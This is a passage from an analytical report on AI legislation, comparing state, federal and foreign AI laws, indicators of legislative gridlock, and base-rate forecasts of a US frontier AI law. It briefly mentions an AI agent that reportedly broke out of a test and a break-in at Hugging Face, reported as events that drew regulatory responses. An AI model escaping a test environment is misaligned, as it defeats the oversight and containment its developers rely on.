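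A first AI law evidently doesn't end the demand for others, since Korean legislators have kept writing bills. They introduced 477 that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in all four years of the previous Assembly. In response, the national AI strategy committee decided on November 6 that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). It made exceptions for defense, which the act does not cover, and for urgent needs such as data centers. The committee also wants to clarify companies' existing duties before adding more.

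In these cases, how quickly a law passed predicts very little about its effect. Laws that passed quickly stalled in Colorado and required almost nothing in Japan, while slower ones in the EU and South Korea took effect in part. California's law took nine months to pass and started on time, probably because it depends on hardly anything the state has to build first. Developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. The European rules that were delayed needed standards and national enforcement authorities.

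By that reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's strongest duties could take effect long after signing, because they depend on regulations and licensed verifiers that don't exist yet.

There is still a case for taking time. The EU's slow talks left room to add foundation models to its law. Reuel and Undheim mostly want faster and more flexible rules, but they acknowledge that political thinkers have long valued stable law for its due process and legal certainty. In the year after California's veto, experts appointed by the governor wrote a report, and the second bill drew on it. Supporters of the first bill could reply that the wait also meant losing the testing requirement.

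The EU spent 38 months on its AI Act and still reached 2026 without the standards the act needed. Negotiating a law doesn't prepare anyone to apply it. Legislators who expect long negotiations could fund the standards and the enforcement office during them.

### State laws and the pressure on Congress

State laws could push Congress to act if companies fear a "patchwork that could disrupt innovation," as Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put it at a discussion that Broadband Breakfast covered. State laws could also make a federal law seem unnecessary if the largest states pass similar enough ones.

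The states already nearly agree on frontier safety. The clearest difference among the three laws is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is generally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A company that reports everything within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The FRONTIER Act sets the same 72-hour deadline, so it would do little to make the rules more uniform for developers. The Japanese draft cites these state deadlines as reference points, which suggests that foreign governments already treat state law as the American position.

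State laws differ more on other subjects, such as algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes and consumer protection, but the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would leave those laws alone. An employer facing different rules on hiring software in Colorado and Connecticut has no reason to lobby for a bill about catastrophic risk. To win votes by promising to end this patchwork, sponsors would have to widen preemption to cover those subjects, and the Senate rejected that broader version 99–1.

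Foreign laws also weaken the demand for uniformity. A developer with customers in Europe and South Korea must assess and reduce the risks of its largest models whatever Congress does. That lowers the extra cost of complying with a similar American law, so companies have less reason to fight one, but also less reason to ask for one.

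## Choosing indicators of governance capacity

Governance capacity is a state's ability to notice a problem, pass rules on it, apply them and revise them. Comparing a dozen laws by date and content gives a rough idea of it. Following one legislature for years or ranking many countries requires numerical indicators, but most of the available ones measure related things rather than governance capacity itself.

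A good indicator meets four criteria. It measures what it is named after, so a count of regulations should not rise when a president repeals one. Two people who apply the definition separately get the same result. It is available before the event it is meant to predict. Politicians can't easily improve it, for instance by introducing another bill.

The last two tests conflict. Early actions, such as giving speeches, require little of politicians, while actions that require more, such as passing a statute or fining a company, come late. The most useful indicators for a forecaster fall in between.

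### Binder's gridlock score

Sarah Binder scores each Congress by the share of important issues on which it failed to act. In Good Authority's *Why Congress’s 2023 was so dismal* (2023), she points out that counting laws gives a narrow law the same weight as one that funds the whole government.

Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, describes three steps:

1. List every legislative issue that the *New York Times* discussed in its unsigned editorials during a two-year Congress, and keep those with four or more editorials. These are the salient issues.
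2. Check news coverage and congressional documents to see whether Congress and the president acted on each one.
3. Divide the number of issues without action by the total.

The score averaged about 40% in the postwar years when one party controlled Congress and the White House. It reached 71% in 2011–12, about the same as the previous worst, in 1999–2000. In 2001–02 it was 34%, but eight of the 35 salient issues came from the September 11 attacks, and Congress acted on all eight. The score for the other 27 was about 44%. An AI catastrophe could likewise lead to a quick law on that one problem without making Congress better at handling other issues.

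The gridlock score uses a loose definition of success. Binder counted a 2012 highway law that lasted two years instead of the traditional six, and a 2011 budget deal whose special committee later failed to find the promised savings, so she thinks the 71% score was probably too low. The choice of issues also depends on the editorial writers of one newspaper, and the final score is available only when a Congress ends.

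For AI, the score depends almost entirely on how finely one divides the subject. If AI is a single issue, the current Congress scores 0%, because it passed the Take It Down Act. If AI is split into intimate images, state preemption, duties on frontier developers, a statute for the government's testing center, and chip exports, Congress has acted only on the first, leaving four of five issues unaddressed, for a score of 80%. Even that is debatable, since the Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state laws was arguably a decision on preemption.

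### Letting a language model keep the score

Binder's original study required her team to read more than 15,000 editorials. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, used CongressRA, a language-model agent that can search databases, for a similar task and produced scores for the six Congresses from 2013 to 2024. The agent searched summaries of all *New York Times* articles, not only editorials, and grouped the results into issues. It then searched summaries of more than 80,000 bills for ones related to each issue and checked whether any had become law. An issue with at least one enacted bill was not counted as gridlocked.

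For 2019–20, the agent found ten issues. Six had an enacted bill: government funding, COVID-19, war powers, technology regulation and privacy, congressional procedure, and health care. Climate change, gun control, police reform and presidential impeachment had none, so the score was 4 out of 10, or 0.40.

Two of those ten results are strange. Congress doesn't impeach a president by passing a law, so impeachment could only count as gridlock. Technology and privacy counted as solved, although the United States still has no general federal privacy law. If we drop impeachment and move privacy to the failures, the score becomes 4 out of 9, or 0.44, so the two errors nearly cancel out.

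Immigration in 2013–14 is a clearer mistake. The search returned 100 bills, one of which had become law, so immigration did not count as gridlocked. But the large reform bill that Congress was fighting over passed the Senate and died in the House. Loffredo and Yun acknowledge that the agent did not always filter out unrelated bills and that they had to review its lists by hand.

They also asked three commercial AI systems to calculate the scores.

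| Congress | CongressRA | OpenAI Deep Research | Claude 3.7 | Perplexity Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.714 | 0.62 |
| 2015–16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| 2017–18 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.4 |
| 2019–20 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.55 |
| 2021–22 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.38 |
| 2023–24 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.65 |

CongressRA rated 2021–22 the most gridlocked of the six Congresses, while the other three systems rated it the least, although Loffredo and Yun describe the patterns as similar. The disagreement starts with the list of issues. For 2013–14, CongressRA found eight, Claude seven and OpenAI's system six, while Perplexity's gave a total of 50. With only eight issues on a list, each one changes the score by more than 12 points.

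These were early 2025 systems. A current agent would search much better, but it would still have to decide what counts as an issue and what counts as acting on it. Anyone who wants a usable score for AI should write down the issues, and the kind of law that would settle each, before the Congress begins.

### Enactment and action rates

An enactment rate is the number of bills that became law divided by the number introduced. Anyone can calculate it from Congress.gov, and two coders will get the same rate if they include the same bills.

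A count of laws passed depends on when it is made and what it includes, as the Congress of 2023–24 shows. Good Authority counted 30 laws in its first year. The total was 78 when The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session* compared it unfavorably with the 344 laws of 2019–20. Congress then passed well over 100 more in its last weeks. Craig Volden, quoted in the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, put the final number at more than 200 bills that became law on their own and another 200 that passed inside larger packages, nearly level with the previous Congress. Axios corrected the headline of *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), changing "laws" to "bills".

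Counting the packaged bills roughly doubles the enactment rate. The late surge is also a reason not to judge the current Congress by its total in early December.

Counts of enacted laws are even more misleading when compared across decades. Congress passes fewer laws now partly because it puts more into each one. Roll Call (2022) found that the average enacted bill had 2.3 pages in the 1950s and 29 pages in the 2021–22 Congress, as of March 2022.

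The number of AI laws a legislature enacts and the share of its AI bills that become law can also move in opposite directions. State lawmakers introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 144. The number of laws rose by 45%, but the enactment rate fell from 15.6% to 11.9% because introducing a bill takes so little effort. The lower rate is not evidence that the states became less able to regulate AI.

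The action rate from the study of 150 federal AI bills is a useful measure of whether members reach decisions, but readers could easily mistake it for a success rate. It counts rejected bills, so a Congress that voted down every AI bill would score 100%.

Volden and his colleague Alan Wiseman publish a more careful alternative, a legislative effectiveness score for each member. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Interest & Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) combines 15 measures of how many bills a member sponsors, how far the bills get and how substantial they are, and now does so separately for 21 subjects. The scores describe members, not the institution. A forecaster can use them to judge whether a sponsor is good at advancing bills, although the subject scores for the 118th Congress came out more than ten months after it ended.

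### Time from proposal to enactment

The delay between proposal and enactment seems like a natural measure of slowness. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers federal documents in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Several of the enacted documents had taken more than a year, and the longest delay was 664 days.

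The measures behind these figures are modest, and none of them puts a duty on AI developers, so they are poor evidence of how long a contested AI law takes. The 664-day figure is for one section of a flood-monitoring law. That section is about a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible research priority. The law on training the government's purchasing staff in AI took 445 days, and a section of an anti-trafficking law about changes to government systems took 435.

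The larger problem is that only bills that passed have a gap to measure. Three of the 150 bills in the earlier study had passed, so their average would ignore the other 147. Congress could improve its average by passing easy bills quickly and letting hard ones die. The gap also cannot exceed about 730 days, because the count restarts when members reintroduce a bill in a new Congress. If the CREATE AI Act became law this month, its gap would exclude the time its earlier version spent in the last Congress.

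The measure is more accurate if it counts time from the first version of each bill and includes unfinished bills as censored cases instead of leaving them out. It then gives the share of bills still waiting after one year, two years and so on. By that method, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, had waited 135 days by December 5 and was still pending.

### Coverage against risk

Hung and colleagues mainly asked whether the government is paying attention to the right things. They took 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents from AGORA whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They used a language model to record which of 14 economic sectors and 24 risks each document mentioned, and whether it covered them in detail. In a separate survey, 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

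The study compares the two with an "attention divergence" for each pair of sector and risk:

- Normalized vulnerability = (expert rating − 1) ÷ 4
- Sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk
- Attention divergence = normalized vulnerability − sector share

For fraud in the finance sector, the experts' median rating was 5, which rescales to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1.0. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud, scams or manipulation, 20% also mention finance. The divergence is therefore 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80. A divergence of zero means that attention matches vulnerability, and a negative divergence means that attention exceeds it.

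A second formula accounts for how detailed the documents are. It replaces the sector share with the square root of the product of the sector share and an adjusted depth, which is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the proportion of documents with detailed measures. If 12 of the 32 documents on fraud in finance were detailed, the adjusted depth would be about 0.44, the square root of 0.20 × 0.44 would be about 0.30, and the divergence would be 0.70. This is a smaller gap than the first formula gives, even though most of the 32 documents contain almost no detail. The square root of a product always lies between the two numbers, so any adjusted depth above 0.20 raises the coverage figure, and the results of the two formulas are therefore not on the same scale.

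The researchers score each sector by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring removes the minus signs, so too much attention raises a sector's score just as too little does. Finance had the largest divergence when they measured attention alone, and finance and health care had the largest when they also accounted for depth.

Finance also shows the measure's main weakness. Several regulators oversee banks under laws that never mention AI, and AGORA generally leaves such laws out. A perfect score for finance would require every document about fraud to mention finance, which is not a sensible goal. Hung and colleagues accept this and ask readers to use the scores to rank sectors, not to measure the size of a regulatory gap. The measure also gives an introduced bill the same weight as a major executive order, and drafters could lower the divergence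 simply by mentioning banks in every document.

The appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks, probably because of a copying error. If the model used the swapped definitions, the 20% in the example refers to a different risk.

The plain counts are more useful than the formula for forecasting frontier AI rules. Of the 684 documents, 123 mention dangerous AI capabilities, and 40 do so in detail. Only 38 mention AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and ten do so in detail. Nine mention risks from AI agents interacting with one another. These counts measure what officials and legislators have written about, and they predate the frontier bills of 2026.

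### Lags in seeing, acting and compensating

Measuring delay from the first bill leaves out the time before a government notices the problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) splits the delay into three parts. Liu focuses mainly on how embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, affects workers.

| Lag | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
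| Observational | Companies deploy the technology | Officials can reliably see the deployment and its effects |
| Institutional | Officials verify a signal | An institution makes a substantive response |
| Distributive | Wages, hours or regional jobs measurably change | Support reaches the affected workers or places |

The most useful part is the definition of a substantive response. The response must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal regulatory or competition review, activate a funded program or deliver material support. Statements and preliminary consultations don't end the measured response time. A forecaster could adopt this rule for AI generally, since it excludes hearings, roadmaps and voluntary accords.

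Liu proposes these measures but reports no values for them, and notes that the illustrative thresholds, such as a 20% rise in robots' operating hours, are untested. Companies could also easily game the measures if they supply the data, so Liu suggests using records that outsiders can audit. A government that sees very little can still have a short institutional lag, because the lag is counted only from when officials verify a signal. Liu therefore suggests publishing the lag in days alongside the share of deployments that officials can see.

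The measure also depends on whose response counts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models within days of a tester reporting a flaw. After OpenAI disclosed in July that an agent had broken out of a test, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation, which ends the institutional lag under Liu's definition. Congress still had not changed any legal obligations 137 days after the disclosure. The response times for agencies and for Congress are both correct, and a single figure for "the government" would hide one of them.

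### Country indexes and the problem with counting laws

Several organizations rank whole countries. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024 with 2023 data, averages four scores: digital infrastructure, human capital and labor policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The United States scored about 0.77 out of 1, third behind Singapore and Denmark. Three of the four scores have little to do with whether a legislature can pass a rule, so a country with good internet and good universities can rank high even if its parliament is deadlocked.

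Oxford Insights, a consulting firm, publishes a Government AI Readiness Index that mainly assesses how well a government could use AI in public services. In 2024, it ranked the United States first. The firm also tracks which countries have published a national AI strategy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses those records but cautions that they show policy intent, not actual progress.

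The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators cover six aspects of governance, including government effectiveness and regulatory quality. The Bank combines many surveys and expert ratings and publishes a margin of error with each score, which the other indexes should do too. But "regulatory quality" measures a government's perceived ability to make sound rules that promote private business, so a country could score well while imposing no duties on AI developers.

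These indexes change slowly and don't measure the prospects of any particular bill. They are reasonable for choosing which countries to compare, but close to useless for predicting whether Congress will act next year. The United States ranks near the top of most of them, yet Congress has not passed a law on frontier developers.

The Stanford AI Index counts AI-related laws directly. Among G20 countries, the United States passed the most from 2016 to 2025, with 25. South Korea passed 17, France and Japan ten each, and China one. China's binding rules on generative AI came from agencies, not the legislature. Japan's ten include a 2025 law that carries no penalties. Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not measure their importance, and that a large package counts as one law however many AI provisions it contains.

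The ten grade 1 bills that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 show why the number of AI laws is a poor measure of regulation. Congress would add ten laws to the American total by passing them separately, but only one by combining the same text into a package, as Obernolte suggested. Either way, developers would have no new duties. A legislature could pass more AI laws than any other by passing study bills like these every year, without ever regulating AI.

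Counts of regulations are also a flawed indicator, because repealing a rule can raise the count. Stanford HAI recorded 58 federal AI-related regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016. Its examples include Trump's order revoking Biden's AI policy and an export rule that the administration rescinded four months after it came out.

Measures of attention are available earlier but are even easier to inflate. Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2021) found in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* that mentions of AI in the Congressional Record more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–18 and the next one. The number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023 and was 102 in 2025, but no law on frontier developers followed. The mix of witnesses may be more informative than the number, since industry's share grew from 13% to 37% over the period that Stanford HAI covers,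 while government officials' share fell from 35% to 10%.

Counting laws becomes useful if one counts only those that reach a fixed grade. On the four-grade scale for AI laws, that would mean counting statutes that put an enforceable safety duty on frontier developers. Congress has passed none. Two coders would agree on this count, and announcements don't affect it, but a count of zero doesn't show whether a legislature is close to acting.

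### Indicators for each kind of paralysis

A forecaster needs different indicators depending on whether legislators cannot agree, lack time, lack knowledge, or have leaders who prefer to do nothing. In the table, a leading indicator can change before a law passes or fails, and a trailing indicator confirms afterward what the problem was.

| Kind of paralysis | Leading indicator | Trailing indicator |
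|---|---|---|
| Members cannot agree | Republican senators committed to the text of one named bill, out of the four that cloture will need from January | Share of AI issues, listed in advance, that have no law when the Congress ends |
| Members lack time | Days that approved AI bills wait for the floor, compared with other bills from the same committee | Share of approved AI bills that expire without a floor vote |
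| Members lack knowledge | Money and technical staff for the federal testing center, and the number of experienced committee staff | Share of a law's required regulations that the agency finishes on time |
| Leaders prefer to do nothing | A scheduled markup of a bill with binding duties, and the White House's written position on it | Bills that pass one chamber by two-thirds and never get a vote in the other |

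The first indicator is the hardest to inflate because senators can lose votes by committing to a text. Hawley's testing bill has at least one Republican senator committed to it, and the draft by Thune and Cruz has at least two.

The knowledge indicators are better at predicting a law's quality than whether it will pass. The testing center's small budget is a sign of how well the government could enforce a law in 2027, but only a weak sign of whether there will be one.

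A stalled bill looks the same on Congress.gov whether Congress lacks the time or the will to pass it. Comparing it with other bills can distinguish the two. The ten Science Committee bills had waited about five months by late November, while the permitting bill went from introduction to final passage in three. One such comparison proves little because the two subjects differ in many ways. But if AI bills keep waiting longer than other bills that the same committee approved just as easily, lack of time is a poor explanation.

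In one case so far, a written White House position predicted a bill's fate better than committee votes did. Judging by the committee votes, Fiefia's bill in Utah looked likely to pass, but it failed after the White House sent a letter opposing it.

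## Estimating the chance of a law by a given date

The White House letter should have lowered forecasters' estimates of the chance that Utah's AI bill would pass, but each new estimate would depend on the earlier one. A repeatable forecast therefore starts with an exact question and a rate taken from past cases, then adjusts that rate for the news.

### Writing the question

The study of 150 federal AI bills found that three, or 2%, had passed. If each of the 150 had an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one passed would be about 95% (1 − 0.98^150). But that bill might be about research fellowships, so the 95% is not evidence that Congress will impose binding rules on frontier developers. If five bills on frontier developers each had the same independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one passed would be only about 10%.

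Both calculations wrongly assume that the bills are independent. The bills face the same president, leaders and calendar, so they tend to fail together. If all 150 passed or failed as a block, the chance of at least one passing would be 2% instead of 95%. Bills also compete, since a Congress that enacted the FRONTIER Act would have little reason to pass a rival.

The 2% itself is about right. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) counted 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) had become law. State legislatures enacted about 12% of their AI bills in 2025, but they would be the wrong comparison for Congress.

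Bills on prediction markets, where people bet on events, show how much the wording of a forecasting question matters. Can We Still Govern?'s *The Only Thing Congress Has Banned Is Itself, Kinda* counted more than 20 such measures in Congress in 2026. Only one had taken effect, a Senate resolution that stops senators and their staff from trading. "Will Congress restrict prediction markets?" could resolve "yes" because of that resolution alone. In March, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, put the chance of any regulation this Congress at "slim to none" (Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*). In November, the Senate passed a ban on bets about war and death (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). Murphy could still be right, because the House has not passed it. But he reasoned that Trump would not let Republicans support such a bill,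 and the Republican Senate passed one anyway.

A question should also cover what happens after a law passes. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, before that law took effect, with one based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

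The worked example below uses this question:

"Will a federal bill become law between December 5, 2026 and January 3, 2029 that imposes on at least one frontier developer a safety duty beyond publishing or reporting information, with a fine or court order for breaking it?"

A provision inside a defense bill would count, and so would the FRONTIER Act, because it would require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. An executive order or a ban on selling chips to China would not count.

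### A starting rate from past waits

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a law passes, given that it has not passed yet. If that chance is the same every year, two formulas are enough:

```
λ = laws passed ÷ total years waited
P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)
```

The chance of a law within t years is P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. Suppose a group of technologies went a combined 220 years without a law, and seven of them got one during that time. Then λ is 7 ÷ 220, or about 0.032 a year, and the chance of a law within five years is 1 − exp(−0.16), or about 15%.

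A technology that still has no law is a censored case. It adds nothing to the number of laws, but all its years of waiting count toward the total years of waiting. People often leave such cases out because they have no end date. The next table shows the effect of leaving them out for the 14 earlier technologies, from steamboats to stablecoins.

| Where the clock starts | Cases included | Laws | Years waited | λ | Chance by January 2029 | Chance within five years |
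|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | All 13 with a clear date | 10 | 345 | 0.029 | 6% | 14% |
| First use | Only those that got a law | 10 | 262 | 0.038 | 8% | 17% |
| First bill | All 14 | 11 | 168 | 0.066 | 13% | 28% |
| First bill | Only those that got a law | 11 | 101 | 0.109 | 20% | 42% |

Each wait is the difference between two calendar years, except for embryo editing, which is counted as half a year. The waits for computer hacking and genetic testing start in 1965 and 1972, taken as the years of their first use. Waits for unfinished cases run to 2026.

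Leaving out the unfinished cases raises the five-year estimate from 28% to 42%. The unfinished cases are human cloning, online privacy and self-driving cars, and 29 years have passed since the first bill on each of the first two. Without them, the table shows only how long Congress took when it did act.

For AI the first-bill clock is the better one, because bills on the largest developers already exist. That gives a starting probability of 13%.

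This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 11 laws. The usual 95% range for λ is about 0.033 to 0.117, which puts the chance of a law by January 2029 between 7% and 22%. The chance of a law also changes over time. Seven of the 11 laws came within seven years of the first bill, at a rate of about 0.085 a year, and the rate afterward was a little over half that.

AI still has no law two years after its first bill. In the same data, 12 technologies had no law at that point, and none got one in the next two years. This is only weak evidence that 13% is too high, because if each had a 13% chance, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of the 12 got a law.

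### Adjusting for the present

To adjust a probability for new evidence, a forecaster can convert it to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 13% chance is odds of 0.13 ÷ 0.87, or 0.15. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster then multiplies the odds by how many times more common that evidence is in cases that end with a law than in cases that don't. Evidence that is equally common in both has a multiplier of 1.

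Past rates already include the effect of disasters, so disasters need separate treatment. Three of the 11 laws, on steamboats, aviation and nuclear energy, came within a year of a visible disaster. Removing them leaves eight laws in 168 years, which gives a 9% chance of a law by January 2029, or odds of 0.10. This is the starting estimate if there is no new AI disaster. The last step accounts for the chance of one.

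**The new Congress and the president.** A friendlier Congress matters less if the president vetoes its bills, so this adjustment combines the two. In the lobbying study of 98 federal issues, the odds of significant change within four years were about half as high where the administration defended the status quo as across all the issues. If the Democratic gains multiply the odds by 1.5, the two effects together multiply them by about 0.8. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, judges that an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be hard unless the rules were watered down. This adjustment could be too pessimistic, because Trump has endorsed independent audits.

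The FRONTIER Act has a full text and bipartisan origins but has had no markup. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the earlier draft as the most serious AI safety bill so far, but expected it to stall because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical. It did stall, but the Democrats' reason no longer applies now that the election is over.

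Prediction markets are a useful check on how much a bill's progress should change the estimate. The Protect College Sports Act passed the Senate 77–22, but traders on the market Kalshi still gave it only about a 50% chance of becoming law in 2026, according to Sports Illustrated's *Protect College Sports Bill Not Expected to Get Through House on Kalshi* (2026). The CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets, had passed the House 294–134 and cleared a Senate committee. Traders put its chance of becoming law in 2026 at 20% in mid-September and 5% on October 10. The October figure is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). Those deadlines were only months away, while the AI question allows two years, but a bill that no committee has approved should still change the estimate only modestly.

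The wording of a prediction market contract matters as much as its price. *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder* (Frances, 2026) describes a contract on how many senators would vote for the CLARITY Act. Traders put the chance of more than 50 votes at 53%, while the market price for the bill becoming law was 20%. The contract covers only the Senate's first vote on final passage, leaves out cloture, and pays out "yes" if the bill passes by voice vote. Anyone who read the 53% as the chance of the bill becoming law would have been far off, and a market on AI legislation could mislead in the same way.

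The Ritz Herald reported that negotiators are discussing an extension of government funding into late March. The Democratic Congress would then have to pass a funding bill within three months of taking office, and AI provisions could be attached to it. But Wiblin considers money for the federal testing center the most natural item for such a deal, and that money would not bind developers.

**Industry demand.** Trahan's switch to a federal minimum that states can exceed took away much of what companies wanted from a federal bill. But Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and a wave of new state laws could revive demand for a single national rule. These two effects roughly cancel out.

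Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or overriding his veto, would take another demonstration at least as shocking as the break-in at Hugging Face. Le and colleagues simulated the effect of a disaster with language models playing politicians, voters and companies. The simulated chance of a license for training frontier models was 8% in normal conditions and 82% after an attack on the power grid. This is weak evidence, because the simulation only shows what the models predict politicians would do. It also conflicts with another result in the same paper, that controls on frontier models remained hard to pass after a cyber incident. Real disasters can also lower the chance of a law, as the 2018 self-driving car death did.

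The table shows how three judges might combine all this. The multipliers are judgments, written down so that other people can replace them.

| | Skeptic | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| New Congress and president | × 0.5 | × 0.8 | × 1.3 |
| Moving bill | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Must-pass host | × 1 | × 1.2 | × 1.3 |
| Industry demand | × 0.9 | × 1 | × 1.3 |
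| **Chance of a law without a disaster** | 5% | 13% | 31% |
| Effect of a disaster on the odds | × 2 | × 4 | × 6 |
| **Chance of a law after a disaster** | 10% | 37% | 73% |
| Chance of a disaster by January 2029 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **Overall chance of a law** | 7% | 25% | 60% |

The last row averages the two chances of a law, weighted by the chance of a disaster. For the middle judge, it is 0.5 × 37% + 0.5 × 13%, or 25%. If that judge adopted the optimist's two assumptions about disasters and changed nothing else, the average would be 36%.

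None of the multipliers is extreme, but the resulting estimates run from 7% to 60%. Small differences in the same direction compound quickly, so it matters whether they are independent. Voters' anger about AI helped elect the Democratic majority, and that majority lets Trahan advance a bill without Obernolte. Someone who raised the odds for the polls, again for the seats and again for Trahan's new bill would be counting the same voters three times. It helps to ask whether someone who already knew the other evidence would learn anything from a new piece. The table leaves out public opinion to avoid this double counting.

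The middle judge's 25% is a reasonable working estimate. The estimate for the earlier, stricter question, which required outside testing of models and fixes for the faults found, should be perhaps half that, since even the FRONTIER Act might not meet those requirements.

#### Two cross-checks

Another way to estimate the chance of a law is to multiply the probabilities of the steps a bill has to get through. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the House passes a binding bill, a 45% chance that the Senate passes the same text, and a 55% chance that the bill becomes law after reaching the president. The product is about 19%. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, because a bill that has already won 60 senators is more likely to be signed than an average bill. The result should be a little low because it leaves out other routes, such as the bill that Thune, Cruz and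 Klobuchar were drafting.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch using the same reasoning. The forecaster gave a 7% chance of halving respiratory infections in the United States by 2040, because vaccines, funding, adoption and measurement would all have to succeed.

The reader can also ask an AI forecaster, such as Autocast from the forecasting site Metaculus, which will forecast almost any question a user types in, according to Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts there still rated them below the top human forecasters on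 such questions. An AI forecaster's overall probability of a law is therefore useful, but its estimate of the chance of a law after a disaster deserves less trust.

### How far AI will have moved by then

A law passed in 2028 may not bind anyone until 2030, because writing the rules could take anywhere from 180 days, the figure in the FRONTIER Act, to four years, the average the GAO reported.

Counting generations helps show how much AI could change in that time. A generation here means a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the largest models. Le and colleagues cite two growth rates for that computing power, about tenfold a year in their introduction and fivefold in an appendix. A generation takes 12 months at the faster rate and about 17 at the slower one.

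| Law signed | Time to write the rules | Duties apply | Generations from now, slow growth | Generations from now, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 6 months | January 2028 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| July 2028 | 18 months | January 2030 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| December 2028 | 4 years | December 2032 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

In the middle row, the largest training run would use about 140 to 1,200 times as much computing power as today's. Members would be voting on duties for systems nobody had yet seen. Companies also release new versions without waiting for a tenfold increase in computing power. At one release every four months, nine would come out before January 2030.

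Even the schedule in the fast column may be too slow. Wiblin points to growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, and that this would greatly speed up progress. A forecaster who takes that seriously should care more about whether any duty applies by the end of 2027 than about January 2029. With a 180-day deadline for the rules, Congress would have to pass the law by about June 2027. If the 25% chance is spread evenly over the period, the chance of a law by then is about 8%, which is probably too high because the new Congress has to organize its committees first.

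Other forecasters expect AI to move more slowly. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. The respondents weighed the possibility of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The superforecasters tended to expect slower progress than the AI specialists, but each group was widely divided.

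According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, during the year, and AI has since solved one. Starting from past rates and adjusting slightly works for most subjects but has worked badly for AI. Some experts think these errors were correlated and amount to one large miss that won't necessarily recur. Until that is clear, the fast column deserves more weight than surveys of forecasters would give it.

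The same warning applies, less strongly, to the 13% starting rate for laws. Past rates should be a better guide to Congress than to AI, because Congress's habits change much more slowly. But if AI causes shocks more often than steamboats or radio did, the chance of a law will be higher than the historical rate. The disaster rows in the judges' table allow for this.

### Government response in published scenarios

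Writers of AI scenarios mostly expect governments to act late, as Branwen did in 2013. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the decisive response comes from the White House, and new legislation plays no important part. After a leak about a dangerous model, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee the leading developer.

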